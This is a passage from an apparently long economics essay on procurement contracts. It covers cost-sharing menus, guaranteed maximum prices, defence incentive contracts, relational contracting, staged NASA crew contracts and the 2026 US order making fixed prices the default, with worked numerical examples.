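Under the best possible menu, the contractor's share is 1 at a natural cost of 90, falls to a half at 95, and reaches zero at 100. The buyer then pays 99.2 on average. The two-item menu achieves three quarters of the possible gain over cost-plus, about 0.6 out of 0.8. Rogerson (2003) proved in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* that a choice between a fixed price and cost reimbursement always achieves at least three quarters of the possible gain if all natural costs within the range are equally likely and the cost of effort rises with the square of the saving.

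The result depends heavily on all costs being equally likely. Chu and Sappington's *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* shows that when high costs are more likely than low ones and the range of costs is wide, the two-item menu can achieve less than 20 percent of the possible gain. A fixed price high enough to attract a typical contractor then greatly overpays the few with low costs.

Chu and Sappington found a better pair of contracts, in which the buyer offers either reimbursement or a contract that shares costs in a set proportion. This pair always achieves more than 73 percent of the gain across the family of cost distributions they studied. In the example above it achieves 89 percent, with the contractor bearing two thirds of its costs under the cost-sharing contract. A buyer who doesn't know which costs are likely should therefore be wary of offering only a fixed price and full reimbursement.

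British regulators have offered menus of contracts to the companies they oversee, according to Oxera. But menus do not seem to explain much of the existing cost-plus contracting. Barbosa reports that Gagnepain and Ivaldi, who studied French urban transport, traced its many cost-plus contracts to local politics, including how much weight politicians gave to workers' pay and shareholders' profits. The theory also assumes that the two sides agree on what the contractor will deliver, so a contractor's choice from a menu reveals something about its costs but does not reveal gaps in the specification, such as a sewer missing from the drawings.

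### Price caps and deadlines in construction

The mixture builders use most often is cost-plus with a guaranteed maximum price. In the formula, the contractor's share is 0 until the price reaches the cap and 1 after that. With a fee of 10 and a cap of 120, the contractor gains nothing by reducing the cost from 110 to 100, but pays for every unit above 110. The contractor therefore has good reason to stay within the cap but none to finish far below it, which helps explain the property lawyer's remark to Chakravarty and MacLeod that such jobs normally reach the cap.

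The owner can correct this by sharing whatever is left under the cap with the contractor. If the contractor's share is 40 percent, a job that costs 100 earns it the fee of 10 plus 4 of the unspent 10. The contractor then has a reason to save, but also a reason to ask for a high cap. Change orders raise the cap, as they raise a fixed price. If the parties set the cap before the architect has finished the drawings, the contractor will want an allowance for whatever may be missing.

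Highway agencies apply a similar formula to time. In A+B bidding, each contractor bids a price and a number of days, and the agency adds a set amount for each day to the price. Suppose the agency estimates that a closed lane costs drivers $20,000 a day. A contractor that bids $5.0 million and 100 days scores $7.0 million, and loses to one that bids $5.4 million and 70 days, which scores $6.8 million. If the winner then pays $20,000 for each day it is late and earns the same amount for each day it is early, it will spend $12,000 on overtime to save a day, but not $30,000.

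Time incentives make a contractor pay for bad luck as well as for slow work, a drawback studied in *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (Lewis and Bajari, 2014). A week of rain could cost a contractor $100,000 if it has no right to an extension. Lewis and Bajari's estimates for highway contracts in Minnesota suggest that stronger time incentives would benefit drivers much more than they would add to contractors' risk. In a 2011 article, they concluded that A+B auctions can produce the best result for society if the agency chooses the incentives well. The auction favours contractors that can speed up cheaply.

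Time suits incentive payments because anyone can count days. An agency that wanted to pay for a road's durability in the same way would have to wait years to measure it.

### Evidence from US defence contracts

In 2010, the Defense Department began encouraging fixed-price incentive contracts, which have a ceiling, for weapons moving from development into production. It suggested starting negotiations from equal sharing and a ceiling of 120 percent of target cost. According to GAO, these contracts grew from 17 to 49 percent of spending commitments on major weapon programmes between fiscal years 2010 and 2019, or from $1.3 billion to $32 billion.

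These figures exaggerate the trend. GAO counted only contracts awarded from 2010 onwards, so the first year covers less than $8 billion in total. The share already reached 50 percent in 2011 and then ranged between 34 and 62 percent. The figures for all of the department's contracts do not have this problem, and they show the share rising from 4 to 13 percent.

One reason for the policy was that contractors had often spent much less than the negotiated costs. Under a firm fixed price they kept the difference, whereas an incentive contract returns part of it to the government. But officials did not always follow the suggested terms. Five of the six incentive contracts GAO examined had sharing terms that could put more risk on the government. On both Army contracts, the government agreed to bear 80 percent of any overrun, up to a limit. An officer on one of them said the team was confident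 in the target cost and expected no overrun. One of the two contracts was running over by June 2020.

GAO also found that the department had never assessed whether the contracts improved costs or schedules. The department completed an assessment in August 2022, and GAO closed its recommendation without describing the results. Two months later, after Congress repealed the underlying law, the Department of Defense (2022) removed a 2019 rule that had told contracting officers to consider fixed-price contracts first, including incentive contracts. A 2026 executive order has since reopened the question of whether fixed-price contracts should come first.

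Older studies give some support to incentive contracts. Arnold and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the department, reviewed five studies published between 1966 and 2001. Two of these compared incentive contracts with cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and found cost growth 6.3 and 5.1 percentage points lower under fixed-price incentive terms. Higher fees reduced the savings to 3.5 and 2.1 points.

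If the sharing formula caused these savings, contractors with a larger share should have saved more. GAO's *Incentive Contracts* (1987) reports that 33 of 62 completed contracts finished above their target price, 27 below it and 2 on it, and that these results were unrelated to the contractor's share. A 1974 study of Army contracts found that a larger share went with larger savings but did not reduce overruns. Only the 2001 study, of 26 contracts, found that a larger share went with lower cost growth overall.

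Arnold and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Contractors may negotiate higher targets to protect themselves. In the example at the start of this section, a contractor that expects to spend 100 but obtains a target of 110 will finish about 9 percent under target and collect 114 instead of 110. The contract would look like a success in the records, but the government would have paid 4 extra. Officers may also choose incentive contracts for predictable work, which would have stayed near its target under any contract.

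Arnold and colleagues found mixed results in their own data. In a sample of 294 contracts, contract type did not explain cost performance, though contractors on incentive contracts were less likely to get their budgets reset. In another sample of 200, cost growth tended to be lower where contractors carried more of the risk, though cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts were an exception. They concluded that the department could not realistically expect to improve its results greatly by using these incentives. GAO (2020) similarly found that contract type made no difference to how well 21 weapon programmes kept to their cost and schedule estimates. In 2017, GAO had reported that officials expected to meet the cost objectives on 15 of 21 incentive-fee contract actions, but a high target could also produce that result.

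A buyer can weaken the formula, as the Navy has done in shipbuilding. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017), more than 80 percent of the Navy's shipbuilding contracts over the previous ten years were fixed-price incentive contracts. In a sample of six, covering 40 ships, the Navy took on more risk for most of the ships than it would have under the suggested terms. It also added more than $700 million in other incentives to five of the contracts, and shipbuilders could earn some of that money even if they delivered late and over cost. Eight of the 11 ships delivered by the end of 2015 had cost more than their targets, one of them by nearly 45 percent. Under the suggested terms, an overrun of that size would have cost the builder about a quarter of the target cost.

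Defense News' *GAO Navy pays shipbuilders to fix construction defects* (2016) reports that the government paid 89 percent of the cost of fixing defects on five of the six ships GAO studied. On the sixth, a Coast Guard cutter with a warranty, the builder paid 59 percent. If a contract counts repairs as part of the actual cost, a builder with a share of 0.4 pays only 40 percent of the cost of fixing its own mistakes. A buyer who shares costs therefore needs separate terms for defects, and a specification clear enough to show what counts as one.

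## Repeat dealing, reputation and experience

A sharing formula gives a contractor a reason to save money on the current job. A buyer who expects to need more work can give it another reason, because she can hire someone else next time if she finds that it padded its costs. Economists call this kind of arrangement a relational contract, which Macchiavello and Morjaria (2022), in *Relational Contracts*, define as an informal, self-enforcing agreement sustained by repeated dealing. They find that such agreements are widespread, both inside firms and between them. If future business can take the place of written terms, some buyers may leave work unspecified because they don't need the specification.

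### When an agreement enforces itself

A contractor that cheats gains once and loses the profit on later jobs. It therefore keeps its word if

**g < p / r**

where g is the gain from cheating once, p is the yearly profit from the buyer's later jobs beyond what the contractor could earn elsewhere, and r is the yearly interest rate. The right side is the value today of receiving p every year, starting next year.

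Suppose a property company hires the same builder for one house extension a year, at cost plus a fee. The builder could pad this year's bill by $12,000, but it earns $3,000 a year more from the company than it could elsewhere. At an interest rate of 10 percent, those future profits are worth $30,000 today, so if padding would end the relationship, the builder does better by billing honestly. This incentive works without a court or a contract clause on padding.

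The sum changes quickly if the company may stop building. In Gibbons's 2001 survey of incentive theory, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a chance that dealings will end after any year has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the interest rate is s and the chance of ending is q, r becomes (s + q) / (1 − q).

| Chance each year that dealings end | Equivalent interest rate | Value of continuing | Does padding by $12,000 pay? |
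|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | $30,000 | No |
| 10% | 22% | $13,500 | No |
| 20% | 38% | $8,000 | Yes |
| 50% | 120% | $2,500 | Yes |

The builder stays honest only while the chance is below 12 percent. Most people who extend a house do it once, so they cannot rely on the threat of taking future work elsewhere. Neither can a public agency that must give every job to the lowest qualified bidder.

The threat also depends on the buyer noticing. Even if the dealings will never end, a builder whose padding is discovered only one time in three loses an average of $10,000 by padding, less than the $12,000 it gains. A company that knows roughly what an extension should cost can therefore trust a contractor more easily.

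A one-time buyer may get some protection from other customers. In the model from Gil and Zanarone (2014), *Testing for the Interaction of Formal and Informal Contracts*, informal agreements work better when cheating one partner ends dealings with several. In the 20 percent row of the table, the builder pads its bill because the company's future work is worth only $8,000. If a second customer whose future work was worth the same would hear about the padding and leave too, the builder would lose $16,000, so it would bill honestly.

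Buyers can also cheat, by withholding a promised bonus. Gibbons considers a buyer who offers a bonus, b, for a quality that both sides can see but no court could judge, such as how considerately a builder treats the tenants next door. She pays it only if b ≤ V(b)/r, where V(b) is her expected profit per period from the relationship and r is the interest rate per period. V depends on b because a larger bonus draws more effort. When r is high, future profits count for so little that she may be unable to promise any bonus the builder would believe.

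Under Gibbons's more general condition, the two sides' combined gain from cheating must be smaller than the present value of their joint gain from dealing with each other. If the builder could gain $12,000 by padding and the company could gain $10,000 by withholding a bonus, the relationship has to be worth more than $22,000 to them together. At 10 percent interest, that takes a joint gain of more than $2,200 a year. How they divide it does not matter, because they can adjust the basic fee.

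Such agreements can fail when business conditions change, even if nobody has misbehaved. For decades, IBM promised not to lay off its employees. Gibbons suggests that the promise became less valuable to IBM as personal computers reduced the demand for mainframes, and the company eventually dropped it.

### Which contract gains more from trust

Repeat dealing could favour either form of payment. In the worked example for the Bajari–Tadelis model, trust favoured a fixed price when it made changes go more smoothly, and cost-plus when it made production cheaper. When trust did both, by the amounts assumed there, the effects nearly cancelled out, and the buyer switched to cost-plus at a complexity of 32, compared with 33 without trust.

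Corts and Singh (2004), in *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice*, describe a similar ambiguity. Repeated dealing may reduce incentive problems, so the buyer has less need of a fixed price. But it may also reduce the cost of writing and managing contracts, which makes a fixed price easier to use. Data are needed to show which effect is larger.

### Offshore wells

Corts and Singh studied this question in offshore drilling, where oil and gas companies hire drilling contractors and their rigs. Most rig contracts in the Gulf of Mexico pay a day rate, a set sum for each day of work, so the oil company carries the risk of delay. Under the main alternative, a turnkey contract, the contractor receives nothing until it has achieved specified objectives, such as drilling to an agreed depth (Sparling 1995, *Turnkey Drilling*). A turnkey contract therefore works like a fixed-price contract,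 and the driller bears the cost if a stuck drill pipe delays the well.

Corts and Singh found that the more often an oil company dealt with a driller, the less likely it was to choose a fixed-price contract. They concluded that repeated dealing and strong written incentives are substitutes in this industry, and that repeated dealing reduces incentive problems more than it simplifies contracting.

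However, oil companies do not assign drillers to wells at random. If they gave their most unpredictable wells to familiar drillers, day rates would be more common with those drillers even if trust had no effect on payment. Corts and Singh addressed this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the differences in familiarity that come from something unrelated to the well itself. The result became stronger, so the matching of drillers to wells had apparently hidden part of the effect.

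Corts later modelled this in *The Interaction of Implicit and Explicit Contracts in Construction and Procurement Contracting* (2012). His model starts from the usual trade-off between the flexibility of cost-plus and the strong incentives of a fixed price, then adds informal promises that repeated dealing makes credible. It gives a reason why regular partners move towards cost-plus, as studies of construction and procurement had found.

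### Custom software and IT services

A reputation can reassure a buyer who has never dealt with the firm before. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected detailed information on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote software to order. They examined how contract terms, both as signed and after renegotiation, varied with features of the firm that plausibly go with a good reputation, including its age.

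Younger firms were more likely than older ones to work at a fixed price rather than bill for their time, and they paid a larger share of cost overruns. If a firm working at a fixed price expects a program to take 1,000 hours at $20 an hour and it takes 1,300, the firm loses the extra $6,000 unless the client agrees to pay some of it. The programmers may have been slow, or the client may have asked for things it had not described, and an outsider can rarely tell which. A client is more likely to accept the firm's account of the overrun, and pay, if the firm has a reputation to lose.

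Risk sharing would suggest the opposite pattern, with older firms carrying more of the overruns, because an established firm can usually absorb a $6,000 loss more easily than a new one. Bargaining power is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a firm with plenty of customers can refuse a fixed price whether or not anybody trusts it. A new firm may also accept harsh terms to get started. In his lecture notes *Firms/Contracts Lecture 1*, the MIT economist Benjamin Olken infers from the theory of reputation that sellers may have to take an early loss to establish a relationship, and that their contracts will change once it is established.

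Kalnins and Mayer (2004), in *Relationships and Hybrid Contracts*, studied 394 information-technology services contracts from one American supplier. Each contract used a fixed fee, time and materials, or time and materials with a cap, which works like the guaranteed maximum price in construction.

Kalnins and Mayer looked at how uncertain each job was, how hard its results were to measure, and whether the two firms had worked together before. On average, repeat customers used fixed fees less often. The supplier was the same for every job, so the result cannot come from customers giving easier terms to a better company. But the customers who came back were presumably those who liked its earlier work, and a single supplier may have had its own pricing habits.

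### Trust, learning or selection

All three studies found effects in the same direction, but trust in the sense of the formula above is only one possible explanation. The two firms may also have learned to work together, or the buyer may have rehired only contractors that had done well.

If the prospect of future business keeps contractors honest, buyers who expect a long relationship should write looser contracts, whatever has happened so far. Laboratory experiments give this idea only partial support. In Beuve and Desrieux's *Repeated Interactions and Endogenous Contractual Incompleteness*, pairs of players who could identify each other chose in every round how complete to make their contract, and the experimenters varied the chance that the game would continue. Past dealings affected how much players invested in complete contracts more than the prospect of future dealings did. Wu (2020),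 in *Determinants of Relational Contract Performance*, similarly found that a history of cooperation can matter at least as much as the conditions that theory emphasises. Buyers in these experiments seem to give more weight to how a partner has behaved than to the future business it could lose.

Partners might learn to write better specifications together. Reynolds found something like this with the Air Force engines, whose later contracts set firmer prices after the flight tests. This kind of learning should lead repeat partners to use fixed prices more often, but the three studies found the opposite. Partners might also learn to work without specifications. A driller that has worked for an oil company many times knows how its engineers like a well finished, so nobody has to write it down.

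Ryan Kellogg's *Learning by Drilling* measured this kind of shared experience using records of nearly 20,000 wells drilled between 1991 and 2005. Oil producers and drilling contractors became more productive together as they gained experience with each other, and a rig generally lost some of that gain when it moved to another producer. On average, a rig that worked for only one producer improved more than twice as much as one that changed producers often. The finding held after Kellogg accounted for the possibility that some pairs were well matched from the start. This learning also strengthens trust, because a partner that is hard to replace is worth more to keep. In the property company's case, a builder whose experience with the company raised its extra profit from $3,000 to $5,000 a year would stay honest even with a 20 percent chance each year that dealings would end.

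Selection also fits some of the evidence. Bajari and colleagues expected owners who negotiate to rely on a contractor's record, and found that negotiated building jobs in Northern California tended to go to larger, more experienced contractors. An owner may agree to pay cost-plus because the builder it has found would not pad anyone's bills. In the Air Force engine contracts, prices were tighter when the manufacturer had a history of disputes, and that history could equally reflect the manufacturer's character or its low expectations of future orders.

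A researcher could separate selection from the other two explanations by following the same pairs of firms from their first contract. The terms should be loose from the start if owners choose reliable builders by reputation, but should loosen as the pair completes more work if trust or learning grows on the job. Corts and Singh's instrumental-variable results and the long drilling records both suggest that selection is not the only explanation, at least in oil and gas.

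### Same work, different contracts

Trust, learning and selection each change the contract without changing the work, so their exact mixture matters little for judging whether the work can be specified. The two towns with identical school roofs signed different contracts because one engineer was short of time, and trust can have the same effect. A university that has used one contractor for twelve years may replace its laboratory ventilation on a two-page brief at cost plus a fee, while a university new to the area pays for full drawings of an identical system and signs a fixed price. The first university's contract does not prove that the work could not be specified, since the second university had it fully drawn.

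An open-ended contract between old partners is still some evidence that the work is hard to specify, because informal agreements last better where a written contract would be a poor substitute. In Gil and Zanarone's model, a contractor caught cheating may keep the buyer but have to work under a detailed written contract. That threat is weak if the written contract would serve nearly as well. Suppose a pair gains $10,000 a year under an informal agreement and $8,000 under a written one, after paying for the drafting. At 10 percent interest, the difference is worth $20,000 today, enough to outweigh a $12,000 gain from cheating. If better drafting tools raised the gain under a written contract to $9,500, the difference would be worth only $5,000 and the informal agreement would collapse. This reasoning does not apply to partners who would stop working together permanently after a quarrel.

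Some invented figures show how much the relationship between buyer and contractor can affect what an open-ended contract implies about the work. Take 100 jobs that a buyer could specify at reasonable cost and 100 that she could not. Suppose buyers who hire strangers use open-ended contracts for 10 of the first group and 80 of the second. Then 89 percent of their open-ended contracts cover work that they could not specify at reasonable cost. If buyers who hire old partners use them for 50 and 90, the figure falls to 64 percent.

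Distrust can mislead an observer in the other direction, because a client may insist on a fixed price even when the work is poorly defined. The young Indian firms worked at fixed prices more often than their older rivals, though nothing suggests that their software was easier to describe. Some of those prices may have covered vague requirements, in which case the new firm paid for whatever the client had left out.

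## Staged contracts and milestones

Strangers who lack the trust to leave work unspecified can divide it into stages and specify each stage after the previous one has shown what is needed. The medieval chapel is hard to price because nobody knows what lies behind the plaster. But its owner can easily specify a first stage of stripping the plaster, photographing the stonework and writing a report. With that report, she may be able to specify the repair well enough for a fixed price.

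### Three ways to divide a project

A buyer can pay first for a design or an investigation, then ask for a fixed price for the recommended work. She usually pays for the first phase by the hour or at cost, because nobody knows how long it will take. Moral hazard matters less in this phase because it is small. If the chapel investigation costs $8,000 and the repair $150,000, a contractor that wastes a fifth of the money wastes $1,600 on the investigation but $30,000 on the repair. Many software teams work in stages of a few weeks.

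With milestone payments, one contract covers the whole project, and the buyer pays a set sum each time the contractor reaches a defined point, such as finishing the foundation or passing a test. Her payments then stay roughly in step with what she has received. But she has still agreed to buy the whole project, even if a test shows that it isn't worth finishing.

With an option, the buyer commits only to the first stage and can then order the next one, sometimes at a price agreed at signing, or stop. This protects her if the project turns out to be a bad idea even though the contractor has done everything right, whereas milestones protect her against a contractor that takes the money and does little.

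Staging also affects what the parties learn about the work. The chapel repair could end up with a firm price that nobody could have set a year earlier, as could the Air Force engines after their flight tests.

### What the right to stop is worth

Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 40 percent chance of producing a result worth 200. Otherwise it produces nothing. A buyer who commits to the whole project pays 100 and receives 80 on average, so her expected loss is 20.

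Now suppose that a first stage costing 10 reveals whether the project will succeed, and the rest costs 90. The buyer always pays the 10, but pays the 90 only if the answer is good. Her average gain is

**−10 + 0.4 × (200 − 90) = 34**

A successful project still costs 100. The improvement of 54 comes entirely from the 60 percent of cases in which she avoids spending 90.

Staging can be worthwhile even if the answer comes late. If the buyer spends 40 of the 100 before she learns it, she still gains 16 on average, and she breaks even at about 67. The accuracy of the answer matters more. Suppose the first stage gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, for good and bad projects alike. Out of 100 projects, the buyer continues with 32 of the 40 good ones and 12 of the 60 bad ones, and her average gain falls from 34 to 14.4. If the answer is right less than about 65 percent of the time,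 she should not start. If she continues whatever the answer, she again loses 20 on average.

### Williamson's case against buying whole weapon systems

Oliver Williamson, co-author of the 2012 survey of transaction costs, applied similar reasoning to American weapons in *The Economics of Defense Contracting* (1967). Since about 1953, the armed services had bought each major weapon as a complete system under one main contract. Williamson argued that neither profit incentives nor closer monitoring could be relied on to control costs while the task stayed so uncertain.

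His main reason was that uncertainty makes almost any cost defensible. Suppose a new missile could use either of two engines, and only research will show which one works. The rest of the missile will cost 60 or 80 with the first engine, and 120 or 140 with the second. If the services buy everything at once, any target from 60 to 140 looks reasonable, and a contractor that spends 140 can blame bad luck. If they buy the research first and it shows that the first engine works, a bill of 120 is hard to excuse. Officials can then hold the overrun against the contractor when they award the next job.

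Williamson thought that both contractors and the military services preferred the uncertainty. Under cost-plus, contractors could hire engineers at the government's expense and use them to win future work. The services could defend their spending to Congress more easily when nobody knew what a weapon should have cost. He was sceptical of the Defense Department's claim that it saved 10 cents for every dollar it moved away from cost-plus contracts with fixed fees. The estimated saving was almost exactly 10 percent three years in a row, which he called "incredibly stable".

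He proposed separate contracts for parts of a weapon that were technically separable. Where work on one part depended on research into another, the services would buy the research first. Where parts could be developed at the same time, separate contracts would show which contractor had done well. Each contract would be perhaps a tenth of the size, so more firms could compete.

Williamson considered four costs of dividing the work:

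- The parts might not fit together. He replied that a main contractor also divides the work among its own teams and subcontractors and has to fit the parts together at the end, so a single contract mostly hides this cost.
- The services would have more contracts to manage, but each would be simpler.
- Smaller contracts might lose economies of scale. He thought this unlikely, because a tenth of a weapon system is still a large job.
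- The work might take longer. He took this objection most seriously, and accepted that a single contract might suit a crash programme. One critic claimed that working in stages would have delayed the Atlas missile by three years. Williamson doubted the figure, and argued that the urgency of one missile did not justify buying every weapon that way.

The theory is more convincing than the evidence for it. Williamson's main example was French aircraft development, which divided its tasks and seemed cheaper and faster than American development. But he admitted that the data were incomplete and that other factors probably contributed.

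### NASA's cargo and crew contracts

As NASA prepared to retire the Space Shuttle in 2011, it began buying flights to the International Space Station, starting with cargo, from companies that owned their spacecraft. According to *Unlocking the Future Space Economy*, a 2026 article from NASA's Office of Inspector General (its internal auditor), the agency signed its first cargo contracts with two companies in 2008. A second round in 2016, worth up to $14 billion, went to three companies.

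Two of the three companies have delivered. SpaceX's cargo capsule has been in service since 2012 and Northrop Grumman's for more than a decade, but Sierra Space's spaceplane, Dream Chaser, has not yet flown. Both working spacecraft currently depend on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, so having two suppliers protects NASA less than it seems to.

NASA divided the development of crewed spacecraft into stages and reduced the number of companies as it went. It first spread about $1.5 billion among eight companies through Space Act Agreements, which NASA OIG (2013) described as legally enforceable commitments without most of the usual government contract requirements. By 2013, Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada were the main contenders. In 2014, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing and SpaceX to finish development, make test flights and then carry astronauts.

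NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019) describes the payment terms. Each development milestone built on the one before. For each regular mission, NASA paid at events such as the flight readiness review, the launch and successful completion, with up to 75 percent of the price due before launch. NASA could not pay for later missions until the company had passed a design certification review by showing that its system met all applicable requirements. NASA added this rule after auditors criticised it for paying cargo companies large sums before they had shown that they could deliver. It waived the rule for one mission in 2018.

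| | Boeing Starliner | SpaceX Crew Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value in 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Development and test flights | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Estimated price per seat, 2019 | $90 million | $55 million |
| Certified to carry astronauts | Not yet | 2020 |
| Regular crewed missions by June 2026 | 0 | 12 |

Starliner made two uncrewed test flights, both with problems, before it carried two astronauts to the station in June 2024. On the way, helium leaked and five thrusters failed. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after 286 days instead of the planned ten or so. In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

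The fixed price left Boeing with most of the extra development cost, as has happened to contractors on some military development programmes. *NASA's IG*, Zimmerman's blog post on the 2026 audit, puts the company's loss at more than $2 billion but gives no source. If he is right, Boeing has lost nearly as much as NASA agreed to pay it for development and test flights.

In November 2025, NASA used its right to stop only in part, cutting Boeing's firm order from six missions to four and keeping the other two as options (NASA, 2025). The following June, NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* questioned $127.9 million in payments because NASA had authorised Boeing flights that might never take place. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA accepted the auditors' recommendation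 to withhold payments until it certifies Starliner.

In September 2026, NASA announced that it planned to take up both options after all, according to ExecutiveGov's *NASA Sets Boeing Starliner Flight Return Plan* (2026). The next flight will carry no crew, and *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives its date as January 2027. That flight corresponds to the first stage in the worked example, so NASA loses much of the value of its options if it commits to the later missions before seeing the result. It may not have committed yet, since a NASA manager said at a press conference that Boeing can't start spending on the two extra flights until she authorises them, as reported in Texas Public Radio's *NASA and Boeing are moving forward with a Starliner launch* (2026).

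NASA has reasons to continue with Starliner despite the poor results. SpaceX operates the only American spacecraft now carrying astronauts to the station, and CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* reports that NASA wants a second one available when SpaceX retires its capsule. According to The Space Review, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that witnesses routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Managers who believe this have another reason to continue, and are unlikely to use an option to stop.

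### Where staging fails

By the end of the first stage, the supplier who did it knows the job better than anyone else. Suppose that in the worked example a rival could also do the second stage for 90, but would first have to spend 20 learning what the original supplier already knows. The original supplier can then charge almost 110, and the buyer's average gain falls from 34 to 26. If nobody else could take over, the supplier could charge almost 200, and the buyer would lose about 10 on average, so it would do better not to start the project.

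A buyer can protect herself by agreeing the price of later stages at the outset, but this protection is weak if she feels she can't do without the supplier. NASA had agreed a table of mission prices with Boeing, yet in 2016 it agreed to pay $287.2 million more than the fixed prices for Boeing's third to sixth missions. NASA feared a gap in flights, caused partly by Boeing's 13-month delay in completing its design certification review, and wanted to keep a second supplier. NASA OIG judged $187 million of the extra unnecessary and noted that NASA had not asked SpaceX for an offer, although SpaceX needed 24 months to prepare a mission and Boeing needed 32. According to SpaceNews, NASA replied that nothing showed Boeing would have accepted less. Boeing disputed the auditors' findings and denied that it had considered withdrawing.

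To agree the price of a later stage early, the parties must also be able to describe that stage. They can do this for the sixth flight of a capsule, but not for the chapel repair. The chapel's owner would do better to make sure she owns the investigator's report and can show it to other builders.

Separately designed parts may fail to work together, and the number of possible mismatches grows faster than the number of parts. Three parts form 3 pairs and ten parts form 45, though many of those pairs never touch. Using a single contractor does not remove the problem. Boeing was responsible for the whole Starliner, yet the spacecraft's thrusters ran beyond the limits they had been qualified for, and investigators traced their poor performance to heat and to the design itself. Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, whom Williamson quotes, also warned that worrying about how parts fit together before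 anyone knows whether they work can delay a project by years.

A contractor can meet a milestone without making the progress that the milestone was meant to show. NASA's Office of Inspector General found in 2019 that NASA had let Boeing and SpaceX postpone or change some of the components and capabilities that their uncrewed test flights were meant to demonstrate. A flight could then count as a completed test while revealing less about the spacecraft. NASA also had a right to some of Boeing's flight-simulator data and did not use it. A buyer can reduce this problem by paying only for results such as a certified spacecraft, but the contractor must then finance years of work itself, which Boeing could do but which might bankrupt a smaller company.

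Some work has no intermediate result that anyone can check. Suppose a company pays a mathematician to prove a conjecture. After six months, she may have forty pages of partial results that are worthless unless the last step works, and she and the company may not know whether it will. Milestones could then measure only her effort, as in federal contracts that pay for a set amount of research work.

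The company can still stop, but it has little basis for deciding when. In the worked example, a buyer who has spent 10 and learned nothing must spend another 90 for a 40 percent chance of 200. She would lose another 10 on average by continuing, so she should stop, and would have done better not to begin. If she continues anyway, perhaps because the result would be worth much more than 200, dividing the work into stages limits the money and time she spends, but she still won't know how close she is to a proof.

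## When governments require fixed prices

On 30 April 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), which makes a fixed price the default for US federal purchases. Officials now have less freedom to choose how they pay contractors. Such a rule could show whether fixing the price makes buyers describe the work better, which voluntary choices can't show.

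### What the order requires

An officer who wants to use cost-reimbursement, time-and-materials or another non-fixed-price contract must justify the choice in writing to the head of the agency. The head must also approve the contract if its value exceeds a threshold:

| Agency | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Department of War (the Defense Department) | $100 million |
| NASA | $35 million |
| Department of Homeland Security | $25 million |
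| All others | $10 million |

If a contract mixes forms of payment, only the part without a fixed price counts towards the threshold. Agency heads also had 90 days to review their ten largest non-fixed-price contracts and try to renegotiate them towards fixed prices. Research, the development of major systems before production, and emergency work are exempt from both the approval and the review.

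Trump singled out consulting, for which agencies committed about $120 billion through cost-reimbursement contracts in fiscal year 2024. The order changes little for ordinary commercial goods and services, because federal rules already prohibited cost-reimbursement contracts for them. But more than two thirds of fiscal year 2024 contract spending was for non-commercial purchases, according to GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026).

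### What has followed

Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues (2026), senior procurement officials at the White House budget office, the Defense Department and two other agencies, gave the first detailed instructions in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402*. Their memorandum softened the order by requiring the new justification only at or above the thresholds and by exempting research entirely. It also extended the requirement to existing contracts with at least 18 months left to run, which agencies have until July 2027 to justify.

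Rhodes and colleagues treat one kind of fixed-price contract like cost-plus, so an agency now needs the same approval to pay a set sum for a set amount of effort. The officials evidently want a defined result as well as a fixed sum.

A proposed regulation would let agencies buy metered services such as cloud computing by usage and count them as firm-fixed-price, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). As with unit prices in building contracts, the agency would still carry the risk of using more than it expected. The government published the proposal on 18 September, with comments due by 19 October, and gave no date for a final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

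The reviews of the ten largest contracts were due by 29 July. As of 6 July, the budget office had issued no memorandum about them, according to the consultancy Redstone GCI's *Fixed-Price Contracting Returns as the Default for Federal Contractors* (2026). Agencies must report to the budget office on their use of other contract types, but the order does not require anyone to publish the results. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), an agency has to take up an option in an existing contract exactly as written, so it cannot simply convert a cost-plus option to a fixed price. It can threaten not to take up the option, and the contractor may then agree to renegotiate.

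In October, the Department of War told contractors that they could keep what they save under fixed prices. According to ExecutiveGov, the department's memorandum describes a margin earned by working efficiently as the intended result and not, by itself, a sign of waste. In 2010, the same department had moved towards incentive contracts partly because contractors were keeping such savings.

The promise matters most for repeat orders. Suppose a contractor can buy a machine for 15 that cuts the cost of each of three production lots by 10. If prices stay the same, the contractor keeps the full saving of 30 and buys the machine. If the department lowers the price of the second and third lots by the full saving, the contractor keeps only the 10 saved on the first lot, which is less than the machine's price, and does not buy it. The memorandum does not settle how much of the saving the contractor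 would keep, because the department will still consider earlier efficiencies when it prices later lots.

### Do loose contracts cause vague work?

Trump argued in the order that cost-reimbursement contracts "frequently allow for poorly defined product or service deliverables", which treats the contract as the cause of the vagueness. The Bajari–Tadelis model reverses this, with buyers choosing cost-plus because the work is expensive to describe. The federal rules match the model, and the text that Rhodes and colleagues issued to carry out the order still reserves cost-reimbursement for work that is hard to define or whose cost is hard to estimate.

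The model is partly compatible with Trump's account, because a buyer who must fix the price has a reason to pay for a better design. The model's worked example shows how a mandate might affect two buyers who would otherwise use cost-plus.

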